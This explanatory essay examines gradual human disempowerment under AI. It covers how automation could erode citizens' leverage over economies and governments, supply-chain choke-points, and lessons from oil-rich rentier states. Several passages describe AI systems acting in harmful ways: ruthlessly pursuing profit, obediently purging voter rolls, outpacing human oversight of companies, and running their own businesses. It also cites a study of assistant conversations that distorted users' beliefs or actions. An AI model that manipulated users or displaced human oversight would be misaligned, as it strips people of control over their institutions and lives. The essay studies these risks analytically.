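# Loss of human control over national economies and states under AI, and whether choke-points could shut countries out of AI-driven growth

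## What loss of control and economic exclusion mean

A country loses control when its people can no longer steer or correct its economy or government because power has passed to AI systems, a small group or a foreign supplier. It suffers economic exclusion when it misses the growth that AI brings elsewhere, either because a supplier or foreign government refuses it something essential or because it adopts AI too slowly. These dangers are separate but related, partly because avoiding one can lead to the other. For example, a government that quickly buys foreign AI to keep up with its neighbours gives the supplier a way to put pressure on it.

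### Three conditions, three invented countries

People can lose leverage over their own institutions, a state can depend on AI that someone else can change or switch off, and a country can miss out on growth that others enjoy. Discussions of AI and national power often treat these three conditions as one, but each can occur without the others.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have explicit leverage over large institutions, through voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicit leverage, because the institutions cannot run without their work, taxes and cooperation. A state that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend rights, even if its rulers would rather not. Implicit leverage is easy to overlook because nobody has yet lived without it. The paper uses "gradual disempowerment" to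 mean losing both forms of leverage step by step as AI replaces people, with no sudden takeover.

Orvany, an imaginary rich country, depends on no other country and misses none of the growth from AI. Its own firms build its chips and models, and its output grows 8% a year. AI does nearly all the work, the government is funded by a tax on a handful of AI companies, and every citizen receives a generous monthly payment. Orvany still holds elections, but a general strike would stop nothing, the government doesn't need taxes on wages, and the police need few recruits. If the government halved the monthly payment and ignored the next vote, citizens would have nothing left to withhold in response. Kulveit and colleagues call the economic side of this "relative disempowerment": people stay wealthy in absolute terms while their influence over the economy shrinks, and the prosperity may hide the change.

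In Belmora, an imaginary country, most people still have jobs, parliament controls the budget, and output keeps pace with the richest economies. But its tax office, hospitals and courts run on a model that a foreign company hosts abroad. When the company changes the model, it changes how Belmoran officials assess claims, possibly without their noticing. The company's home government could also forbid the service altogether. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states like Belmora, whose access to the leading models a producer can withdraw in days. In June 2026, for example, a US government licensing order led a developer to take two leading models offline worldwide. Belmora has not yet lost control of anything, but it will have once the supplier uses its position, or once Belmoran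 ministers start choosing policies to avoid provoking the supplier. The second would be much harder to see from outside.

Sandrey has honest courts, voters who regularly turn out bad governments, and ministries whose own staff can read and repair the software they run on. A foreign government has refused it advanced chips and access to leading models, so it grows 2% a year while its neighbours grow 6%. If they started level, after twenty years each neighbour produces a little over twice as much as Sandrey. Sandrey's citizens have kept their votes and their bargaining power, and no foreigner can switch off their tax office, but they have less money for hospitals, research and defence than their neighbours. The figures would look the same if nobody had refused Sandrey anything and its firms had been slow to change how they work.

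Real countries can suffer two or three of these conditions at once, and can move from one to another. As soon as Belmora's supplier withdraws, Belmora falls behind like Sandrey, and its public services break down too. Sandrey could return to growth by accepting a supplier's terms, but that would put it in Belmora's current position. Either country could also automate so thoroughly that its citizens end up like Orvany's. A government that tries to fix one condition therefore has to check how the fix affects the other two.

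### The AI supply chain

Belmora's exposure and Sandrey's both arise in the chain of industries that produces AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls a firm upstream when it supplies an input and downstream when it buys that input and sells nearer the final user. Furthest upstream, miners and refiners supply gallium, silicon, copper and rare earths. Next come the makers of chipmaking equipment, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Chipmakers use that equipment to produce processors and memory, and package the two together. Data centres house the chips and supply them with electricity and cooling, and cloud companies rent out the resulting computing capacity, or compute. Developers use compute and data to train models, then use more compute for inference, which means running a finished model to do work. Applications are furthest downstream.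 *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) defines them as products that perform tasks for end users, such as assistants and agents (systems that carry out a job over many steps without a person directing each one).

A choke-point is a place in this chain that few actors control and that others would find very hard to replace, so whoever controls it can cut them off. Even a cheap input can be a choke-point. Gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a steep price rise would barely matter to a chipmaker, but running out of it would stop production. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that controlling such bottlenecks can give states and companies power that does not come directly from military superiority. Akimitsu finds that the chain is most concentrated upstream, far from the models that attract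 most public attention. Countries also have the most varied options at the model layer, because some developers publish open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, although those machines still need chips.

### Output, capital and growth

A country's output is the value of everything produced there in a year. Statisticians usually measure it as gross domestic product (GDP), which avoids double counting by including the flour in a loaf only as part of the loaf. Capital is the stock of durable things, such as factories, lorries, software and AI chips, that people have made in order to produce other things. The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year.

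Modest differences in growth rates compound. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. At that pace, output doubles every 35 years and grows almost twentyfold in 150. At 6%, it would double every 12 years.

Output is also income, because what buyers pay for it becomes someone's wages, profit, rent or interest. The part that goes to people for their work is labour's share, and the rest is capital's share. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share in the United States has been around 60% for over a century, with consumer spending at around 70% of GDP. So people have been both the economy's main suppliers and its main customers.

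The income from a country's output need not stay in the country. If foreigners own the data centres in Belmora, Belmora's GDP includes what they earn, but the profit goes abroad. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models a case of this kind with European data. When foreign investors supply the extra capital that automation requires, the income they take home escapes the host country's consumption tax. It also escapes the host country's capital tax if capital is taxed where the owner lives. A government could therefore report healthy growth and collect little from it, so GDP alone is a poor test of whether a country has missed out.

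### Automation as a list of tasks

Many economists who study automation treat production as a list of tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, take the idea from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. Either a worker or a machine performs each task, and automation shifts tasks from workers to machines. In the simplest version of the model, if machines perform a fraction *f* of the tasks, capital receives *f* of all income and labour receives 1 − *f*.

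The result assumes that when a task becomes cheaper, buyers take just enough more of it to leave total spending on it unchanged. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and an income of 100, and spends 1 on each task. If machines do 40 tasks, their owners receive 40 and workers receive 60, which is roughly the split in the United States. If machines take over ten more tasks, workers receive 50. The split depends only on how many tasks machines do. Bastani and colleagues use this version, in which labour's share of income falls one for one as the share of tasks done by machines rises.

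A lower share need not mean lower pay. In the model of Bastani and colleagues, firms can rent as much capital as they like at a fixed world price. When a machine takes over a task, costs fall, and firms compete for the same number of workers until wages have absorbed the saving. The wage comes out as

$$W = \left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{f/(1-f)}$$

where *c* is the cost of having a machine do a task, measured against the wage in an economy with no automation at all. Setting *c* at 0.8, a figure picked purely for illustration, and leaving out the public sector gives these results:

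| Fraction of tasks done by machines (*f*) | Labour's share | Wage, relative to *f* = 0.4 | Output, relative to *f* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.4 | 38.5 |

In the bottom row, workers earn more than six times as much as before, but nine-tenths of all income goes to the owners of machines. A government looking for revenue, or a party looking for donors, would find most of the money with those owners, even though wages alone would look like a great success. Orvany is far down this table.

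The rise in wages depends on the supply of capital. When Bastani and colleagues hold the capital stock fixed, automation lowers wages in their main scenario. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a more general result for competitive economies in which doubling all inputs doubles output. For any given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at one particular labour share. Further automation raises wages when labour's share is above that level and lowers them when it is below.

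In the task model, automation also raises growth. In Zeira's version, the long-run growth rate of output per worker is *g*/(1 − *f*), where *g* is the rate at which general know-how improves. Part of any extra output goes into new machines, which produce more output, and this feedback strengthens as machines do more of the work. With *g* at 1.2%, growth is 2% a year when *f* is 0.4, 4% when *f* is 0.7 and 12% when *f* is 0.9. Because 1 − *f* is labour's share of income, automation that speeds up growth in this model also shrinks the share that workers receive. Automating more to solve Sandrey's problem would therefore move Sandrey closer to Orvany's problem.

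The simple version does not fit the historical record, because machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries and it implies that growth and capital's share should both have climbed throughout the twentieth century, when in fact both stayed fairly stable. Aghion and colleagues discuss two ways to fix the model. The first, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks for workers about as fast as machines take over old ones, so *f* hardly changes. The second, which is Aghion and colleagues' own, drops the assumption of constant spending on each task. If tasks are "weak links", all essential and hard to substitute for one another, then when some get cheaper, buyers increase their purchases of them less than proportionally. They therefore spend less on those tasks and more on human work, which is still scarce. In one example, machines take over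 a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated fraction approaches 100%, but capital's share levels off at about a third, leaving about two-thirds for labour.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the opposite result from a different premise. If computing power can perform all economically valuable work, the economy eventually automates every task that growth depends on. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, even if people still do some inessential work. The disagreement is about whether there will always be some essential task that only humans can do. Past data cannot settle this, because past automation never came close to testing it.

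### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model reached at least 16 hours on this measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats any reading above 16 hours as unreliable because the test has too few long tasks. AI also does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models lead 26% of the company's research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). American and Chinese organisations released 147 of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counts for 2025.

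This is still a long way from replacing most human labour. METR warns that even an eight-hour result would not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a program can score, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that are hard to score.

Several of the most serious claims about AI and nations do require that replacement, or something close to it. They include the claims that an economy could run without its people's work and that a government could fund itself without taxing wages. Claims of runaway growth also rely on it. In the working-paper version of his essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, which delays the large gains.

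Claims about dependence and denial already apply, because they do not require AI to be better than people at most work. A supplier can refuse to sell chips, a foreign government can order a company to stop serving customers abroad, and a country can adopt a useful technology ten years late. A supplier has leverage over a ministry if the ministry has built its routines around one system and could not replace it in time. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the security exposure "prospective rather than immediate" because basic failings still account for most successful computer intrusions, but they expect it to compound as the models improve.

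It is harder to say when people would lose leverage, because leverage need not fall in step with labour's share of income. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny fraction of a country's income but can still bring the country to a halt, so people might keep real bargaining power at a low labour share if they hold critical jobs. Leverage could also fall first. A government that automated only its police, army and tax collection would need much less cooperation from the public, even while most citizens still had jobs.

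## How an economy can stop serving the people who live in it

People steer an economy as workers, consumers and owners. A nurse who quits a badly run hospital makes it harder to run, a shopper who changes brands moves money from one factory to another, and shareholders can vote out a board. Kulveit and colleagues argue that millions of such actions keep economies roughly in line with what people want, but only while production needs people, and that AI could end that need.

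Institutions also give people many things without being asked, because they depend on those people. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, to distinguish it from explicit controls such as strikes and boycotts. A mining company in a remote town might build a clinic because sick miners dig less ore, even if the owners don't care about the miners and the miners never demand a clinic. Once machines dig the ore, the company no longer has that reason to keep the clinic open, and the miners have to fight for it. But striking no longer works, because the mine keeps running without them. A boycott likewise hurts a company only if it relies on the boycotters' money.

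### From lost wages to lost influence

The process starts with ordinary business decisions, such as a company replacing its invoice clerks with AI because it costs less. The clerks' wages then go to the owners of the AI and the machines it runs on. If only one company does this, little changes, because the clerks find other work. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about AI becoming cheaper than people for almost all work, including the new jobs that displaced workers would normally move into. Wages would then make up a shrinking share of income, and so fund a shrinking share of spending.

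While wage earners buy most of what an economy makes, the surest way for companies to profit is to make things that wage earners want. As wage earners' share of spending shrinks, investment moves towards what governments, machine owners and other companies want, even if nobody decides to neglect people. Those buyers may want chips, power stations and more data centres.

Competition can push companies to hand decisions to AI, as well as jobs. Suppose two wholesalers use AI to order stock, and one of them requires a manager to approve every order. If the manager's corrections make the orders worse on average, that wholesaler will have slower deliveries and emptier shelves until it drops the rule or loses its customers. In a summary of a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI and sees the share price fall sharply,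 because the AI had the better strategy. The board keeps all its legal powers, but it can't use them to overrule the AI without hurting the company. Early adopters see nothing wrong with this, because AI makes them more successful, and their success pushes competitors to copy them.

All of this can happen without AI disobeying anyone, and obedience can itself cause harm. An insurer may profit from rejecting valid claims, but some of its staff will resist doing so, which gives customers a little protection. Replacing those staff with software that pursues profit without hesitation removes that protection. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow such incentives more ruthlessly than people do.

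They also claim that people could lose their influence permanently and, in the extreme case, that humanity could die out. This is a much stronger claim than the economic argument, and it depends on governments failing too, because a government that still answered to its people could tax the machines and pay for whatever the market had stopped supplying.

### Richer, with less say

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and machines do 40% of its tasks. If income divides in the same proportion as tasks, as it does in the simple task model, wages come to 60. Decades later, machines do 90% of the tasks and output has risen tenfold.

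| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that machines do | 40% | 90% |
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 100 |
| Income from machines | 40 | 900 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 10% |

If the number of workers stays the same, average pay rises by two-thirds. These figures follow from the wage formula of Bastani and colleagues if a machine does a task for about 94% of what a worker would cost in an economy with no automation, so the machines don't have to be very cheap.

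If everyone spends what they earn, the wage earners' market has grown from 60 to 100, while the machine owners' market has grown from 40 to 900. A company that ignored wage earners used to give up 60% of its possible sales, and now gives up 10%. A drug company choosing between a treatment for wage earners and a luxury for machine owners would have a much stronger reason than before to choose the luxury.

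Some goods may also become harder for wage earners to get. Suppose everyone spends 5% of their income on electricity, and the supply triples from 100 units to 300. Wage earners used to buy 60 units but now get only 30, because the combined income of machine owners is nine times theirs. This happens even though wage earners can buy more of most other things than they used to.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative loss of influence from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford what they need. The wage earners in the example have lost influence without becoming poor. They would become poor only if the same thing happened with essentials such as food, housing or heating, and nobody compensated them.

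*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes prosperity from influence. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. The paper puts influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, since people can reasonably disagree about which forms of influence matter. The wage earners in the example still have an obvious remedy in taxing income from machines. A one-third tax would raise 300, three times total wages. But their ability to get it passed depends on their influence over the state, which automation may also weaken.

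### Who owns the machines

An obvious objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people who lose influence as workers will regain it as owners, since the 900 has to go to someone. If every citizen held an equal share of the machines, people would receive the whole 1,000 through wages and ownership, and their spending would guide production much as it does now. Many people already own a little capital through savings and pensions.

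Ownership is very unequal, though. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reports that 42% of Americans held no stock in 2022. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded stock well over 0.9. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, typically their own homes, and an ordinary house gains little from automation. Small savers also have trouble investing in private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell suggests that full automation could raise the Gini figure for income to about 0.95, even if rich and poor saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63. On these numbers, ownership would keep a few people in control of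 the economy, but everyone else would still lose control.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) doubts that even those few would stay in charge. Europe's landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, but within 200 years they were minor players. The growth came from factories and railways, and newcomers captured most of it. Beren expects AI systems that run their own businesses to be the newcomers next time. If 1% of the wealth goes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners' share halves after about 70 rounds. If half goes to newcomers, the owners' share falls below 1% after seven rounds. Beren thinks incumbents in past economic revolutions probably kept less than half.

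But the aristocrats lost out to other people, and AI systems can't accumulate fortunes unless people let them own things. Beren concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build such independent AIs. Trammell expects old fortunes to become more secure, because when the entrepreneur is an AI, and therefore capital, its profits go to whoever already owns it. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, questions the assumption that humans would still own the capital. Whether they would depends largely on what laws people make about AI and property, and on whether they can enforce them.

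Beren's point about managers is harder to dismiss, because it applies no matter who owns the shares. Shareholders know little about what happens inside a company, and those with tiny stakes in several hundred companies have little reason to find out. People with pensions are even further removed, since they invest through a fund and usually several middlemen. They can collect returns for forty years without influencing a single decision. If AI managers worked faster than any owner could follow, even large shareholders would have almost as little influence.

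Dividends also don't restore implicit leverage. Workers have that leverage because an economy needs their labour. Shareholders don't have to do anything for the economy to run, so their income is only as safe as the courts that protect it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues more broadly that AI which replaces labour weakens society's incentive to care about people and entrenches those who already have power. Broad ownership would protect people well against poverty, but it would protect them against loss of control only if they could understand what their companies were doing and afford to overrule it.

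### Goods valued for the person who makes them

People may keep earning a large share of all income because other people want a human to do the work. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas starts with the example of Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that lose some of their value if you take out the human. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality, art and craft.

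The historical model is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, because people can eat only so much and spent their growing incomes on other things. Imas cites research attributing over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to people getting richer, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. If AI makes standard goods very cheap, people should have plenty left over to spend on things that other people make or do. Imas and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one, apparently because bidders felt that AI could always produce another.

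Trammell replies that people keep inventing new things to buy. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict how a much richer society would spend its money. The Mongolian might reason that people would soon have all the yogurt, yurts and horses they could use, and would spend the rest on singers. Instead people invented many other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed negligible. AI may speed up that kind of invention. Earlier in the interview, Imas had argued that performers are the wrong comparison and that doctors are a better one, because patients may pay extra for a human to deliver a diagnosis even if machines do everything else. Imas also said that economists can't settle the matter because nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human in most jobs.

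Even if Imas is right about jobs, workers may not keep much influence. Patel pointed out that money would keep flowing out of the human economy, because people would buy machine-made goods but machines would not need baristas. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial. A strike by every barista and personal trainer would not slow the data centres. Nurses and teachers would have more leverage, since nearly everyone depends on them at some point, but the industries that produced most of the wealth could still operate without them.

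### Bottlenecks and backlash

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society, but expect this to happen only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption trails invention by decades in fields where mistakes endanger people. On this view, the cautious wholesaler could survive for a long time, because regulators, insurers and habit would keep its competitors' managers approving orders too.

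This is a good reason to doubt that people will lose their influence within a few years, but a weaker reason to doubt the argument itself, which is about where competition leads and already assumes gradual change. Companies also profit from removing bottlenecks, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to remove some, for example by making drug testing faster.

A slow change may also be harder to resist. In the interview with Patel, Imas described how telephone companies automated their operators' work from about 1920 to 1940. The operators found other jobs, but at lower pay. Imas thinks a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would count as a national emergency and get a quick government response, as the pandemic did. If people moved gradually into worse jobs over twenty years, the government might not respond.

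Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a deeper criticism than the one about pace. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely and nothing counteracts this. Jedlička finds this implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before what they fear has happened. The result could be a reversal, a long conflict or very different outcomes in different countries. Jedlička doesn't show that the resistance would win. If it comes, its timing matters a great deal, because workers can use the threat of stopping work only while employers still need them.

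### What the figures show so far

Labour's share of income in the United States remains close to its long-run level of about 60%, and economists disagree about whether it has fallen at all over the past 20 or 30 years. Imas told Patel that changes in accounting may explain some of the apparent fall, and that the proportion of prime-age Americans in work was the highest on record apart from the peak in 2000.

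Figures on particular jobs are harder to find. Imas complained that nobody really tracks which jobs are being created or destroyed, and that O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation, is rarely updated.

High employment and a labour share near 60% are poor evidence against the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which concerns an economy where AI can do nearly everything. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour in the United States. Machines have mostly made workers more valuable, because each machine needed people at some stage of production. Trammell told Patel that even in American computer and electronics manufacturing, capital's share is only about 50% once you count the labour that went into the supplies and the machines. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this kind of number should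 change first, as whole supply chains start to run without people.

A few researchers have tried to measure disempowerment more directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent messages exactly as Claude had drafted them and later regretted it, and one told Claude "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and a change in who was giving feedback could explain it. Users gave the moderate and severe cases more thumbs-up ratings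 than average.

The study measures effects only on individuals, but Sharma and colleagues suggest how these could spread to the economy. People will compete with others who use AI before they have to compete with AI working alone. If those AI users win business while letting the software judge for them, the economy could drift away from what people value without employment figures showing it, because nearly everyone would still have a job.

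*The Agentic Economy* (2026) collects figures on AI investment, business adoption, robots and energy demand to see whether economic activity is shifting from people to machines. It does not estimate any effect on jobs or inequality, so it can show that machines are spreading but not that people are losing influence. To show that, economists would need to know who is doing the spending. Total consumer spending is not much help, because it combines what data-centre owners spend with what cleaners spend.

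## How a state can stop needing its citizens

People who lose influence over the economy could try to regain some of it through government. But their influence over government depends partly on the state's need for money, soldiers, police, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that these needs do more than elections to keep governments in line with what people want, and they argue that AI could replace most of what people now provide.

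### Taxes, soldiers, officials and votes

Taxes on wages give a government a reason to care whether people are healthy, educated and in work. People can also withhold these taxes. Open tax strikes are rare, partly because employers usually deduct the tax before paying workers, but people can also work less, emigrate or ask to be paid in cash. If AI companies earn most of the country's income, the government can tax those companies and will lose little revenue when citizens refuse to pay.

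*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends this to jobs that people want humans to keep doing. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but a government that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for the school. This weakens Imas's case for lasting human work, because governments pay many of the teachers and nurses whose jobs look safest from automation.

A government that wants to crush a protest needs people who are willing to do it. In August 1991, hardliners seized power in Moscow and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, but special forces refused to carry it out and the coup collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, who can disobey orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. Suppose a government needs 10,000 police to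 put down a revolt and a third of them would refuse. It would have too few to do it. If drones and surveillance software do the work of 9,500 of them, the government needs only 500 people and can choose the most loyal. The surveillance software may also find the organisers before the revolt starts.

Officials can also refuse orders. A president who wants opposition supporters off the electoral roll needs clerks to delete them, and a clerk can stall, say no or call a journalist. An AI system that maintained the roll would delete the names at once, unless somebody had designed it to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect this obedience to attract governments, since AI officials would not take bribes, build factions or object on moral grounds. Citizens might like them too, because services would get faster and petty corruption would fall. But if AI also drafted and interpreted the law, people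 might need AI to find out what their rights were.

Elections can stop constraining a government even if nobody interferes with them. A defeated government leaves office partly because it expects soldiers, officials and taxpayers to stop cooperating if it stays. Without that expectation, it would leave only if it chose to respect the result. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder loss, in which politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing much else.

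Retired people are an awkward case for this argument. They can't strike, don't serve in the army and pay little tax on wages, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. So votes can protect people who have no economic leverage. But this example doesn't show what would happen if nobody had leverage, because retired people live in states where the soldiers and officials are still human and where younger voters expect to retire one day.

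Governments may automate even if they see the danger. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep people in charge of defence and administration to fall behind rivals that hand more of this work to AI, much as a cautious company loses customers to a less cautious one.

### A budget with half the wage taxes gone

Suppose that Orvany, the invented country whose government is funded by a tax on a handful of AI companies, started with the tax system of an average member of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), members collected an average of 33.7% of GDP in tax in 2023, the latest year with final figures for all of them. On average, 49.2% of that revenue came from personal income tax (23.7%) and social security contributions (25.5%). Most of that money comes from wages, although people also pay income tax on other income,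 such as dividends.

If Orvany's output is 1,000, its government collects 337, including 166 from income tax and social contributions. Automation then eliminates half of that 166, and the government replaces the lost revenue with a levy on five AI companies. For simplicity, output and all other taxes stay the same.

| Source of revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax and social contributions | 166 | 83 |
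| Ordinary company tax | 40 | 40 |
| Taxes on consumption, property and everything else | 131 | 131 |
| Levy on five AI companies | 0 | 83 |
| Total | 337 | 337 |

The levy only has to be about as high as the government's old tax rate on wages. If labour's share halves from 60% to 30%, wages fall by 300 and the owners of machines receive an extra 300, of which a levy of 83 takes 28%. This works only if Orvany can tax the profits, so it suits a country that hosts the AI companies much better than one that buys from them.

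The government can pay for the same hospitals as before, but it now depends on different taxpayers. Each AI company pays about 17, or 5% of all revenue. If all wage earners paid equal tax, a tenth of them could once have withheld that much by refusing to pay. Now it would take a fifth, while a single AI company could do it by moving its profits abroad. A finance minister would therefore have good reason to ask the five companies what they wanted before writing a budget.

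Even after losing half its wage taxes, Orvany isn't much like an oil state. The levy supplies a quarter of its tax revenue, whereas Drago and Laine put oil's share of state revenue at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies replaced all 166 in wage taxes, they would supply 49% of Orvany's tax revenue. To reach the Saudi level, they would also have to replace about half of its remaining taxes.

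So far, governments have moved in the opposite direction. The OECD (2025) reports that between 2023 and 2024 personal income tax revenue rose in 28 of 36 member countries, as governments raised effective tax rates on labour to meet spending pressures. Social contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26. Relying on a few companies for revenue is also risky. In Norway, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, company tax revenue fell by 2.2% of GDP in 2024 alone. If revenue from Orvany's AI companies could fall as sharply, a prudent government would keep some taxes on its people.

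### What oil has done to governments

A rentier state gets its income from a resource or asset, such as oil, so it needs little tax from its citizens. Political scientists have long argued that this makes a government less accountable. In early modern England and France, people demanded representation when their rulers tried to tax them. A ruler with oil can keep taxes low and avoid provoking that demand. The ruler can also use oil money to buy supporters or pay for a larger army to deal with opponents.

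Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross examined whether fuel exports as a percentage of GDP predicted a state's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, five years later. The analysis controlled for the state's earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and worldwide changes from year to year. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, lost about 1.5 points. Other mineral exports also lowered the score, but food and other farm exports didn't. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them rather than to the state.

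Oil did more damage in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that begins exporting $10 billion of oil a year, Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per person was $800 beforehand, but 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Tax explains only part of oil's apparent effect on democracy. States that relied more on taxes on income, profits and goods were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the apparent effect of oil by only 17%. The link between tax and democracy also faded within two or three years. Ross counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on people, so the study can't show what happens when a government replaces one with the other, as Orvany did.

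Comparisons between countries have a more general weakness, because Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own pasts, using data from 1800 to 2006. Using a method called fixed effects, which gives each country its own baseline, they found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. They also looked separately at 53 states that relied on resources, and concluded that 45 had benefited or seen no effect, while eight might have suffered. A footnote in Ross's own paper reports that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when fixed effects were used.

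Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often, or five times as often if only larger producers count as oil states. When the model allowed for a break around 1980, oil had a strong effect even with fixed effects. Andersen and Ross think the reason is that a few Western companies kept most of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on it. They also criticise Haber and Menaldo for studying the 53 states without a comparison group. Most oil states did become more democratic, but by less and more slowly than other countries.

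This is good evidence that oil can keep a dictatorship in power, although it covers about 25 years and comes largely from one worldwide wave of democratisation. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that in Latin America, oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without.

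The evidence that oil can destroy a democracy is also weak. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is a different claim. Drago and Laine themselves cite research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI income works like oil income, it is more likely to keep China from becoming democratic than to end democracy in the United States.

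### Norway and Oman

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it found oil. It had an honest civil service, sound courts and a press that kept watch on both. It saved much of the oil revenue in a public fund, which Drago and Laine value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Ross saw no sign that oil had harmed democracy there. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can overcome the resource curse, but warn that few countries have them and that building them takes a long time.

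Norway also never stopped taxing its people. In 2023, income tax and social contributions supplied 45% of Norwegian tax revenue, according to the OECD. They came to about 19% of GDP, compared with 17% in the average member country. So Norway shows that a strong democracy can handle a large extra income while its citizens still pay for much of the government, but not whether the same institutions would hold up if those taxes disappeared.

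Undemocratic states with similar resource income can treat their citizens very differently, as Oman and Equatorial Guinea show. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

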